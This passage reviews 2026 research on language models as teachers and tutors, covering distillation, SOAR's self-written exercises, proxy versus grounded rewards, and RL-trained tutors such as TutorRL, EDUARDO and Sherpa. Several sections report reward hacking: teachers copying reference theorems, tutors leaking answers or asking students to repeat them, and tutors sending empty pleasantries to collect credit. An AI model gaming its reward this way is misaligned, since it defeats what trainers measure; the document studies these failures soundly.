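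In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward to train a model that rewrites R1's reasoning. It keeps the RLT's penalty for implausible steps and adds a check that the rewrite leaves the student's predictions about the answer largely unchanged. A rewrite earns nothing if it still contains abandoned attempts at a solution. They rewrote 8,819 of 30,000 pieces of reasoning. A 7B student trained on the result averaged 54.2% on six mathematics tests, compared with 51.8% for one trained on the original reasoning, and the gain held across three training runs.

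Training on the original reasoning lowered the student's average on two broader tests of general knowledge from 70.0% to 56.3%, while training on the rewritten version raised it to 71.1%. The student scored almost as well (70.5%) when the researchers replaced the same 8,819 pieces with reasoning the rewriter had produced before its reinforcement learning, so text from a model similar to the student was enough to protect general knowledge. This simpler replacement brought no gain in mathematics (51.5%), where the trained rewriting did help.

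### When knowing the answer makes a worse teacher

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often produced weaker students than one with 32 billion. Teachers with nearly equal accuracy can also produce students of different ability. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with accuracies of 58.98% and 58.92%, the second of which was trained to keep its reasoning short. The student reached 58.96% accuracy with the first teacher and 56.88% with the second, probably because the second discouraged steps that the student needed.

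Much of the work in 2026 uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and a teacher scores each token. If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student did, training makes the student more likely to write it. Otherwise, training makes the student less likely to write it. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but is given extra information, such as the solution. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) distinguishes how much this information helps the teacher solve problems from how much the teaching improves the student, which has to work without the information. It finds that a model that solves problems well with the extra information can be a bad teacher.

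*PAST* (2026) proves with a small example that such a teacher can perform a task perfectly and still teach the student nothing. The student must write a string of all zeros or all ones, but it picks each digit at random. With ten digits, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position, so it would always succeed by itself. But that digit is equally likely to be zero or one, and the earlier digits don't indicate which. Averaged over many attempts, the teacher's advice is to pick at random, which the student already does.

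*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) therefore judges a teacher by the change it causes in the student. Its ideal teacher satisfies

> log T(a) − log S(a) = A(a) / β − log Z

T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token a, and A(a) is how much writing token a would raise the student's chance of success. β controls the strength of the teaching, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a student is equally likely to factor an equation or expand it, and succeeds 60% of the time after factoring but only 20% after expanding. The values of A are then 0.2 and −0.2, and with β = 0.2 the ideal teacher recommends factoring with a probability of 88%, even if the teacher itself could solve the problem more easily by expanding.

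*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) applies the same idea to an existing teacher. It encourages the teacher's suggestions where they raise the student's expected reward and discourages them where they lower it. Q-Teaching instead relied on the teacher's own value estimates.

### Preparing a teacher on unfinished work

A teacher that judges a student's attempt has to reason from the student's partial work, including any mistakes. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* tests this ability in a 4B teacher by having it continue attempts by a 1.7B student, cut off at four points between 20% and 80% of their length. The teacher could not change anything before the cut. The table compares the original teacher with one trained to solve problems from the start and one trained to finish the student's attempts. All figures are percentages averaged over eight mathematics tests, and the last two columns give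 the score of a student trained by each teacher.

| Teacher | Solves alone | Finishes student's work | Student, judgements only | Student, with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 53.7 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Trained to solve | 61.6 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| Trained on student's work | 60.2 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.7 |

Training the teacher to solve problems improved its own solving by almost four points but did not help its student. The teacher trained on partial work produced the best students, even though it was a slightly worse solver than the solver-trained teacher. Because all three teachers started as the same model, this is unusually direct evidence that being better at solving problems does not necessarily make a model a better teacher. The advantage over the solver-trained teacher also persisted across three student training runs with takeovers.

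In a takeover, the teacher briefly continues the student's attempt. This happens when the teacher's most likely next token marks a second look, such as "wait", and none of the student's five most likely tokens does. Takeovers added between 5.4 and 6.4 points for every teacher, while preparing the teacher on partial work added about two.

### Choosing where to correct a student

Some attempts go so wrong that the teacher follows the student's mistakes. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls this teacher drift. In one example, a student reasoning in Korean kept writing that a twelve-sided shape has ten sides. The teacher corrected the number the first two times but later predicted the same mistake, even though it had the reference solution.

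The method looks for the point where drift begins by keeping a running average of the ratio between the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to what the student wrote. When this average stays close to 1, the teacher mostly agrees with the student, and the method discards the teacher's judgements from there on. The teacher then tries to finish the problem from that point, and the student learns from the earlier part only if the teacher reaches the right answer.

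The cutoff came, on average, 7% to 10% of the way through an attempt. A 1.7B model taught on whole attempts averaged 9.95% accuracy across ten languages. Stopping at the cutoff raised this to 10.76%, and adding the check that the teacher could still reach the answer raised it to 11.60%. The benefit was clearest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, where an 8B model scored 7.6% untaught, 5.5% when taught on whole attempts and 9.0% with the selective method. In English, the 4B and 8B models did slightly worse with the selective method than when taught on whole attempts.

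In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the student finish its attempt before the teacher steps in. The teacher, a 72B model, finds the earliest mistake and corrects only that step, and the student continues from there. If the student then succeeds, the correction was probably sound and the attempt becomes training data. Because the teacher reviews a finished attempt, it avoids the difficulty Teo and colleagues' teachers had in judging unfinished reasoning.

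Correcting the student's own attempts also limits how far mistakes spread. A student that has only imitated perfect solutions has no practice at recovering from mistakes. Under the assumptions of Lyu and colleagues' analysis, with a 1% error rate per step on a 20-step task, the average number of extra wrong steps is at most 1.9 for an imitator and 0.2 for a student trained on corrections.

In the experiments, a 7B student that imitated complete solutions averaged 43.0% on eight tests of mathematics and factual research, and one trained on corrected attempts averaged 46.1%. Reinforcement learning that started just before each corrected mistake raised this to 52.3%, slightly above the teacher's 51.1%. Two thirds of the improvement over imitating complete solutions therefore came during reinforcement learning.

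### Frontier models as teachers

Kim (2026), in *Compete then Collaborate*, compared Claude, Codex, Grok and Gemini as teachers of programming. Gemini solved 77% of 150 hard problems, Claude and Codex 69% each, and Grok 50%. The students' results hardly support using these scores to rank the models as teachers. A 7B student that already specialised in code solved 76.7% of a separate set of 150 easier problems before training. Its score fell to 74.0% after imitating Claude's solutions, 70.0% after Codex's and 69.3% after Grok's. Kim trained no student on Gemini's solutions alone.

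The student did better after practicing on the teachers' problems than after imitating their solutions. It solved four of 68 hard problems before training and two after imitating the combined solutions of Claude, Codex and Grok. After reinforcement learning on the same training problems, with a reward for passing each program's tests, it solved five or six. Kim concludes that teachers should build exercises for a student instead of pooling answers for it to copy. The result suggests this, but the difference is only a few problems.

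### Weak teachers and stronger students

If teaching is partly a separate skill, a weak model might learn to instruct a stronger one. *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to write instructions for frozen students with 7 billion. The teacher's reward is the student's average score with the instructions minus its average without them, so it is a grounded reward for help on the current task. On most tests, the student did better with the trained teacher's instructions than alone. Instructions from the same small models before training brought no such gain, and those from the much stronger GPT-4o-mini slightly lowered scores on two of the three tests.

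The largest mathematics gain Ge and colleagues report is a 98% relative improvement on MATH-500. A student must start at about half marks or lower to nearly double its score, so this gain cannot apply to a student that is already strong. The students were also frozen, so the experiment does not test whether they could later do more without the teacher.

A weak teacher can also improve a stronger student's weights. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the contrast between a 4B and a 0.6B model as a training signal for a stronger student, which gained 6.0 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. *Allspark* (2026) instead trains a weak teacher to take turns with a frozen copy of itself in a single line of reasoning, then replaces the copy with a stronger model. The teacher was not trained with that stronger model, but it raised accuracy in several settings on 96 visual puzzles.

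## A teacher that writes its own exercises

Cetin and colleagues' teacher explained problems from an existing collection and could see the solutions. A harder case is a set of problems that the student always fails, with no worked solutions and no easier problems to practise on. Reinforcement learning can't start there because the student has no successful attempts to learn from. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could solve this with a method called SOAR, in which it writes exercises for a copy of itself. They reasoned that a model unable to solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule, and that practising on these could help the copy learn to solve the difficult problem.

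### Goals of the right difficulty

Earlier teachers of this kind earned rewards for setting goals of suitable difficulty. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGO*, trained a teacher to set goals for a student in grid worlds with locked doors, keys and chests. Each goal is a tile that the student has to change, for example by moving onto it or opening the door there. Akakzia and colleagues' teacher followed a script, but this one learns from a reward:

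> +0.7 if the student reaches the goal in t\* steps or more
> −0.3 if it takes fewer steps or never reaches the goal

The threshold t\* rises by one whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row in more than t\* steps. A teacher that keeps setting the same goals therefore loses reward as the student gets faster. In one run, the teacher first set nearby tiles as goals, then goals that required crossing rooms and opening doors, and finally goals that required clearing obstacles.

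On the two hardest of six tasks, students with this teacher averaged 0.44 and 0.17 out of 1, while all six rival methods scored zero. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.44 and 0.34, so some runs probably solved these tasks and others never did. The teacher also shared in the reward when the student completed the real task, but most of its guidance came from a proxy, how much effort each goal took the student.

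Many language-model systems use a similar proxy. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, one model both writes coding tasks and solves them. If some attempts at a task succeed and some fail, the reward for writing it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Calculating this reward takes little extra computation because the model attempts the tasks anyway. But as *CompassPlay* (2026) points out, two tasks with the same success rate can differ in how much they help with the problems that matter.

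### SOAR's two loops

SOAR starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. One copy becomes the teacher and the other the student. The aim is to

> choose φ to maximise the average of R(θ′), where θ′ = RL-update(θ, X)

Here φ stands for the teacher's weights and θ for the student's. X is a set of exercises the teacher writes, θ′ stands for the student's weights after reinforcement learning on X, and R is the student's accuracy on the hard problems. The formula has the same nested form as the machine-teaching formula, but the SOAR teacher treats the student as a black box.

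In the outer loop, the teacher writes 256 questions with answers, which the algorithm divides into four sets of 64. In the inner loop, the algorithm trains four copies of the student on each set for ten steps, then tests them on 64 of the hard problems. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the student's accuracy before training. The algorithm then resets the copies. Every question in a set earns the same reward, so a useless question can get credit for the effect of the other questions.

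The teacher never gets the hard problems or a description of the student, whereas Liu and Wu's teacher gets a student profile. Its prompt is the same in every round. The prompt suggests subjects and a format but includes no sample questions, because teachers in early trials often just copied them. The teacher learns what the student needs only from the rewards.

A promotion rule lets the student's progress build up. When the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a trained copy replaces the student as the baseline. The algorithm picks the exercise set with the highest reward, then the copy with the median result among those trained on that set. The researchers keep the exercises in that set as promotion questions. Rewards usually drop after a promotion, because the old exercises help the improved student less and the teacher has to find new ones.

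The scores in this example of one round are invented. Suppose the student solves one of the 64 hard problems before training.

| Set | Problems solved by its four copies | Reward, in points | Reward minus average of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1.3 |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.8 | −2.3 |

The last column determines how the teacher changes. It becomes more likely to write questions like those in sets A and C, and less likely to write ones like those in B and D. The average reward for the round is just under 1 point. If the previous two rounds averaged 0.8 and 1.4, the three-round average is about 1.06, which is enough for a promotion. A copy trained on set C that solved three problems becomes the new baseline, and later copies have to solve more than three to earn the teacher a reward.

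The researchers fix the final goal, a higher score on the hard problems. The teacher chooses the intermediate goals, in the sense that it decides the topic and difficulty of each exercise. It never states these goals or checks whether the student has reached them, so it is still some way from being an autotelic teacher.

### What the students gained

Sundaram and colleagues took their hard problems from MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench, three collections of competition mathematics. They kept only the problems that the model failed all 128 times it tried, and set half of these aside for testing. This left 360 test problems from MATH, 714 from HARP and 158 from OlympiadBench. They trained teachers on MATH and HARP, and used OlympiadBench only to see whether the exercises helped on a different collection.

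The table shows the percentage of test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). In every row except the first, a fresh student trained on the hard problems, with or without extra exercises. For OlympiadBench, the SOAR exercises came from the HARP runs.

| Extra exercises | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No training at all* | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
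| SOAR's promotion questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| All 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

SOAR's exercises raised the student's score by 9.3 points on MATH and, before rounding, 4.2 on HARP, or roughly 30 more problems solved on each. These gains came from only 128 to 256 exercises. The student was still poor at the hard problems, and its success rate on a single attempt at a MATH problem rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%.

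A model can fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. If it solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 32 attempts. This can explain how an untrained model solved 7.5% of the problems it had failed 128 times. The filter let through many problems that the model could already solve, though very rarely. SOAR usefully made rare successes more common, but the results don't show that it made impossible problems solvable.

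The method is also sensitive to how the teacher writes its exercises. When the teacher wrote each question and its answer in separate steps instead of together, students trained on 128 of its exercises reached only 8.0% on MATH, no better than students trained on the hard problems alone.

### Rewarding difficulty instead of progress

To find out whether the grounded reward mattered, Sundaram and colleagues trained three more teachers in the same way but with a proxy reward. Each question earned 1 − s if the student solved it at least once in 32 attempts, and nothing otherwise, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. The expected reward is highest for questions that the student solves about 11% of the time, although their summary of the work describes it as a reward for questions solved about half the time.

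Fresh students trained on 128 questions from the proxy-rewarded teachers reached 14.1% on MATH and 9.6% on HARP, compared with 19.1% and 11.2% for students of the grounded teachers. The proxy-rewarded teachers were also less reliable. Some taught very well, but students of one of the three made little or no progress on any of the collections. With so few teachers, that one failure has a large effect on the average, so the size of the grounded reward's advantage is uncertain.

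The questions themselves differed more clearly. The table's diversity score estimates how many distinct topics a set of 128 questions covers. Claude-4.5-Sonnet judged whether each question made sense and whether the answer was right.

| Source of the questions | Diversity | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Proxy-rewarded teachers | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
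| Grounded teachers | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's promotion questions | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Teachers trained with the proxy reward lost about 70% of their diversity, probably because the proxy scores each question separately. A teacher can find one kind of question that scores well and write it 64 times. Under the grounded reward, 64 versions of one exercise would get little reward unless they helped with a range of hard problems.

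The proxy may also explain why these teachers gave more correct answers. A question earns no reward if the student never gives the teacher's answer, and a student is more likely to reach a right answer than one particular wrong one.

### Useful lessons with wrong answers

Only about a third of the promotion questions had correct answers, compared with over half of the proxy-rewarded teachers' questions, yet students learned more from the promotion questions. The slides for a talk by Sundaram, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, include some of the exercises. An early one is to find the area of a one-metre-wide path around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, and its answer, 50, is correct. A later one is to find x in f(x) = (x² + 1) / (x − 1), and its answer is 2, although nothing in the question determines x.

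Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a student that is stuck, the content and structure of a question matter more than a correct answer. One possible explanation is that the teacher and student, which began as the same model, make similar mistakes. For a quarter of the promotion questions, the judge found sound reasoning with a mistake in the final calculation. A student that sets up such a problem properly and then makes the same mistake earns the full reward, so training strengthens the good steps along with the bad one. If the student never gives that wrong answer, the question does little good or harm.

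The comparison shows that correctness is a poor measure of a lesson's value, because someone checking the teachers' answers would have preferred the teachers whose students learned less. It doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless, since the two groups of questions also differed greatly in diversity. Training students on the same questions with the answers corrected would test that directly.

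Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that keeping bad exercises out matters more than the choice of reward. In their experiments, one model wrote short Python programs and also learned to predict their output. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three reward combinations they tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations they tried.

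Some of the unfiltered runs failed because the programs had no single right output. Others failed because the student earned its reward by agreeing with itself and learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In those runs, a teacher whose reward used the true outputs sped up this collapse, probably because its tidy programs made it easier for the student to settle on one answer.

None of these rewards measured whether the student had improved on separate problems, so the experiments don't test SOAR's reward. SOAR also accepts any exercise in the right format but discards what the student learned unless the rewards are high enough for a promotion, whereas Pu and colleagues' students kept every update. Both results fit the view that a system has to reject bad lessons, either by inspecting them beforehand or by testing the student afterwards.

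### Better teaching without better solving

After training, the SOAR teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, as might be expected, since its reward never depended on solving them itself. So a model can become better at writing exercises without becoming better at the task they prepare students for. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* found the opposite, that a teacher can become a better solver without producing better students.

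Much of SOAR's teaching ability was present before training. The untrained model's exercises sometimes worked as well as those from trained teachers, and training mainly made good exercises more frequent.

Work on software repair also suggests that a teacher doesn't have to be better than its student at solving the tasks. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a student solved 195 of 688 repair tasks before training and 208 afterwards, although its teacher solved only 192. The teacher could help because it solved some tasks that the student failed. However, the gain is small, and this teacher supplied its own solutions, whereas SOAR's teacher had none.

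### The cost of measuring progress

Each SOAR run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Most of the work in each round is testing whether the exercises helped, which requires training 16 copies of the student. A 200-round run therefore includes 3,200 short training sessions and yields at most a few hundred promotion questions. Where suitable easier problems already exist, it makes more sense to use them, since 128 real MATH problems did better than SOAR on two of the three collections and almost as well on the third.

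Sundaram and colleagues also checked whether the extra computing alone could explain the gains. When they gave a student four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem, it reached 12.4%, compared with 18.9% with SOAR's exercises. But going by their figures, this control probably used no more than about 400 GPU-hours, so it doesn't match SOAR's total computing. Training for longer didn't help either, as scores on the test problems eventually fell.

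SOAR did badly when *CompassPlay* rebuilt it for a 7B coding model. Average accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% in coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% in mathematics, in a run that used 109 GPU-hours. This is weak evidence against the original result, because it comes from a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, and the teacher wrote coding tasks while its reward depended on progress in mathematics. The run also lasted only 20 rounds, whereas the first promotion in Sundaram and colleagues' example run on HARP came at around round 27. In SOAR's favour, Sundaram's slides mention new results with 8B models that follow the same trends, but give no figures.

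*CompassPlay* proposes a cheaper substitute for measured progress, based on gradients. The gradient for an exercise gives the direction in which the student's weights would have to change to reduce its error on that exercise. The teacher's reward is

> cos(g, g_ref)

where g is the gradient for the exercise and g_ref is the gradient for a set of reference problems. The reward is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. An exercise therefore earns more if learning it should also help with the reference problems, and the algorithm can calculate this without training a copy of the student.

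With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward led to 58.4% accuracy in coding and 50.4% in mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. But calculating gradients takes time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the lead was only about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

A measure that takes less compute can also let the teacher take shortcuts again. In a second experiment, the teacher wrote theorems for a student to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This time the teacher saw its reference theorem, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of it. A copy has almost the same gradient as the original but gives the student nothing new to learn. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought the share of near-copies below 0.5%. SOAR avoids this shortcut because its teacher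 never sees the problems that determine its reward.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) removes even the need for the student to attempt each new exercise. It trains a probe, a small predictor that uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate how useful an exercise will be. Exercises that the probe rates highly but the student fails then serve as negative examples for the next probe. Without these updates, the teacher could learn to exploit the probe's mistakes.

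### Showing the teacher the target

Proxy rewards may look adequate in short runs but fail in long ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher and a student on 3,323 Lean theorems for up to 200 rounds. When the teacher's reward depended only on the student's success rate, the teacher drifted towards writing long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "either this or that", which made them hard but not useful.

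To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues showed the teacher an unsolved theorem and asked it for a simpler related one. A third model, the guide, scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and they multiplied the difficulty reward by that score. With the guide, the 7B student eventually solved more of the theorems than a 671B model given four attempts at each. From the learning curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the method's solve rate would level off 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone.

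*GASP* (2026) also shows its teacher a hard problem, this time in coding. The teacher first writes an easier version, called a lemma. It then writes a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the original problem again. Hiding the original encourages the teacher to raise the difficulty gradually from what the student can already do, instead of copying the problem's surface features.

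These teachers have a more explicit target than SOAR's teacher, and their exercises can be scored without training 16 students. But their designers have to decide more of what makes an exercise good. Bailey and colleagues wrote their guide's instructions after reading the theorems from a long test run, and told it to give lower scores to theorems with the flaws they had found. SOAR's designers never had to define a good exercise. If they had, they might not have thought to allow exercises with wrong answers.

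## Tutors rewarded for what the student can do alone

SOAR's teacher could not give away the answers to the hard problems because it never saw them, but a tutor who talks a problem through with a student has to decide at every turn how much to say. Too little help leaves the student stuck, while too much prevents learning because the tutor has done the work. Learning scientists call this the assistance dilemma. Language models usually give the answer, since their training mostly rewards immediate, complete responses.

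Two projects from October 2026 used reinforcement learning to train tutors through conversations with simulated students. The tutors and students are all language models, and the students' weights stay fixed during training. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes EDUARDO, a tutor rewarded when the student can solve a new problem using only the student's own notes. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Sherpa, a tutor rewarded when the student can solve the problem they discussed, but which must teach each student in the way that student wants. Both projects respond to an earlier tutor, TutorRL.

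### A penalty for telling

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained TutorRL from a model with 7 billion weights. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve each of the chosen mathematics problems between 1% and 60% of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, it attempted the same problem again several times with the whole conversation in its context. The tutor's reward was

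> share of correct answers − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, 0 otherwise)

The judge is another language model that looks for leaked answers and unhelpful tutoring, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a student answers correctly 95% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after good hints. The tutor then earns more reward by giving the answer unless λ is above 0.35. The right penalty therefore depends on how much the tutor can achieve with hints, which varies between models and changes during training.

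Solution handover means giving the student the answer or leaving only trivial work. The table shows how often it happened with different penalties and how much the student's success rate rose.

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in success, in points | Solution handover |
|---|---|---|
| *Untrained tutor* | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
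| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty for handing over the solution, training tripled how often the tutor did so, and the student's success rose more than with any penalty. Tutors with little or no penalty often phrased an answer as a question, such as "2+3=?". Larger penalties generally reduced both handover and the student's success, though not steadily. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model specialised for tutoring, handed over the solution in only 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's success by just 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a later test of whether the student can apply the lesson to something else would measure learning better.

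### A new problem and the student's own notes

For EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues changed the test to a transfer test, which uses a problem that the tutor did not teach. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem with different numbers or a different story but the same method of solution. If the conversation is about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the student must then find the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50, so remembering "53" doesn't help. They made 8,671 such pairs, rejecting rewrites that were much easier or harder for the student than the original.

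Second, they hid the tutor's messages from the student during the test. The student still sees its own earlier messages, with "(hidden)" in place of each of the tutor's, so an explanation can raise the score only if it led the student to write something useful.

The student attempts the new problem 16 times, and if it does better than before the conversation, its gain is

> gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

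If the student solved the problem 25% of the time before and 55% afterwards, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, or 40% of the possible improvement. A rise from 70% to 82% also counts as 0.40, because the student had less room to improve. If the student does worse, the gain is the difference between the two rates, so a fall from 25% to 15% counts as −0.10. Like SOAR's grounded reward, this one depends on measured improvement, but it takes much less computing because it doesn't require training the student.

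Third, a judge model checks each conversation in two ways. One check fails the tutor for saying anything mathematically false or leaving a student's mistake uncorrected. The other fails the tutor for giving away the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything. Leading questions count too, since asking what the student gets by factoring out x reveals that factoring is the method. If the tutor fails either check, its reward is −0.2, however much the student gained. Otherwise the reward is the student's gain, minus a penalty if the tutor writes or reasons at great length.

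Macina and colleagues used the same settings for tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion weights. The largest tutor's average gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29, and it still handed over the solution in 9% of conversations. The 14B tutor's handover rate fell from 98% to 32%. When they tested TutorRL in the same way, it handed over the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it started from. Both figures are much higher than those in the TutorRL paper, probably in part because EDUARDO's definition of handover is stricter.

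### Why the tutor kept giving answers away

The check for handover might be unnecessary, because the tutor gets no direct reward for stating an answer under this test. To find out, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4B tutor several times, leaving out one part of the method each time. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a real tutoring conversation.

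| Version | Solution handover | Gain on the new problem | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31% | 0.25 | 78% |
| No pass-or-fail checks | 61% | 0.23 | 65% |
| Reward from the taught problem | 47% | 0.23 | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 13% | 0.24 | 65% |

Without the checks, handover nearly doubled but the gain barely changed. The student's own messages stay visible during the test, so if the student repeats a solution the tutor laid out, it can still see the working. During development, some tutors exploited this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. The student then solved the new problem about as well from copied working as from its own.

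Telling and teaching therefore earned about the same reward, so a model that already tended to give answers kept doing so. In LeCTR's counterexample, by contrast, the reward favoured advisers that chose their students' moves for them. Here, the checks worked because they lowered the reward for telling.

The gain is also a weak way to compare tutors. Nearly every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and TutorRL's untrained starting model scored 0.14 despite giving away 93% of the solutions. Some of the gain may not require teaching. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors send empty pleasantries and get credit for the improvement the student made by working alone. Testing a student that had written notes without a tutor would show how much of the gain comes from the student's own work.

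The low rate of handover when the tutor's words stayed visible is misleading. That tutor often used up its space on private reasoning, so 27% of its messages reached the student blank, and a blank message can't give anything away. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small differences in gain mean little, but the rise in handover from 31% to 61% is much harder to attribute to chance.

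### What the tutor stopped doing

Training led the 27B tutor to question the student more and to give fewer explanations and answers. In a separate set of simulated lessons based on real tutoring sessions, guiding questions rose from 23.2% of its moves to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%.

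In one lesson, the student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. The untrained tutor explained that one kept adding 2 while the other kept multiplying by 2, and told the student which option to check. The trained tutor asked for the key difference between the sequences, and the student gave the explanation.

The reward contains no bonus for requests for justification, so Macina and colleagues describe them as something the tutor discovered. But other parts of the training favoured such requests. The tutor's instructions said that students remember far better what they put into their own words, and one check penalised tutors for dictating text to the student.

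The tutor stopped setting independent work, which fell to 0.0% of its moves. Good human tutors gradually withdraw their help and let the student try the next problem alone, which helps over several problems. EDUARDO's conversations cover one problem and end with a test, so independent work brings no reward before the conversation ends, and the tutor learned not to set it. Longer lessons with several problems might bring independent work back.

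Prompting can achieve much of what this training achieved. With a plain prompt, EDUARDO scored 0.44 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how rigorously the tutor pressed the student's reasoning. When the prompt also described how the lessons would be scored, Claude rose to 0.92 and EDUARDO to 0.67. EDUARDO's clearer advantage is that it needs less private reasoning. With the plain prompt, the other models used 2.4 to 6.2 times as much per turn.

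### Students who want different kinds of help

Sherpa is based on the idea that a fixed notion of good teaching would suit only some students. It uses seven kinds of student, all created from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Six of them each prefer a different form of help: feedback on the latest attempt, a division of the problem into subgoals, a comparison of two approaches, a reason for each step, a demonstration of a single step, or an independent check of a result. The seventh has no preference.

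Just telling the small model to have a preference didn't work. When it got the wrong kind of help, it often wrote a complaint but kept solving the problem. Xu and colleagues therefore put two gates between the teacher and the student. The first blocks any message that contains the final answer or a calculation that gives it. The second blocks any message that doesn't suit the student's preference.

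Suppose the student wants subgoals and the teacher starts with a calculation. The second gate blocks the message, and the teacher receives a scripted complaint asking for a step-by-step plan. This uses one of the teacher's ten turns. If its next message explains the current subgoal and how it helps with the whole problem, the gate lets the message through and the student replies.

At the end, the student attempts the same problem eight times with the accepted part of the conversation in view. The teacher's reward is the student's accuracy on these attempts minus its accuracy without any conversation, which averaged 36% on the evaluation problems. Xu and colleagues trained teachers on different kinds of student, then tested each teacher on all seven kinds. The table shows the students' accuracy after teaching. Its last column covers only the students that want reasons, demonstrations or checks,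 which no teacher trained with.

| Students used in training | All seven kinds | Kinds not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| *None (untrained teacher)* | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| No preference | 52.0% | 48.3% |
| Want approaches compared | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Want feedback on their attempt | 61.2% | 55.4% |
| Want subgoals | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| All four of these kinds | 69.0% | 65.1% |

Most of the rise from 52.0% to 69.0% did not require training on several kinds of student, since a teacher trained only on students who wanted subgoals reached 68.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest that subgoals are particularly helpful to this student model. The benefit of variety is clearer for students with unfamiliar preferences, where the teacher trained on four kinds of student beat the subgoal teacher by about five points. It stayed ahead in two repeats of its training, scoring 61.5% and 66.7% on those students.

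The teacher doesn't know the student's preferences at the start, but the student reveals them in its scripted complaints. Sherpa therefore learns to act on requests, which is easier than diagnosing a need that the student can't express.

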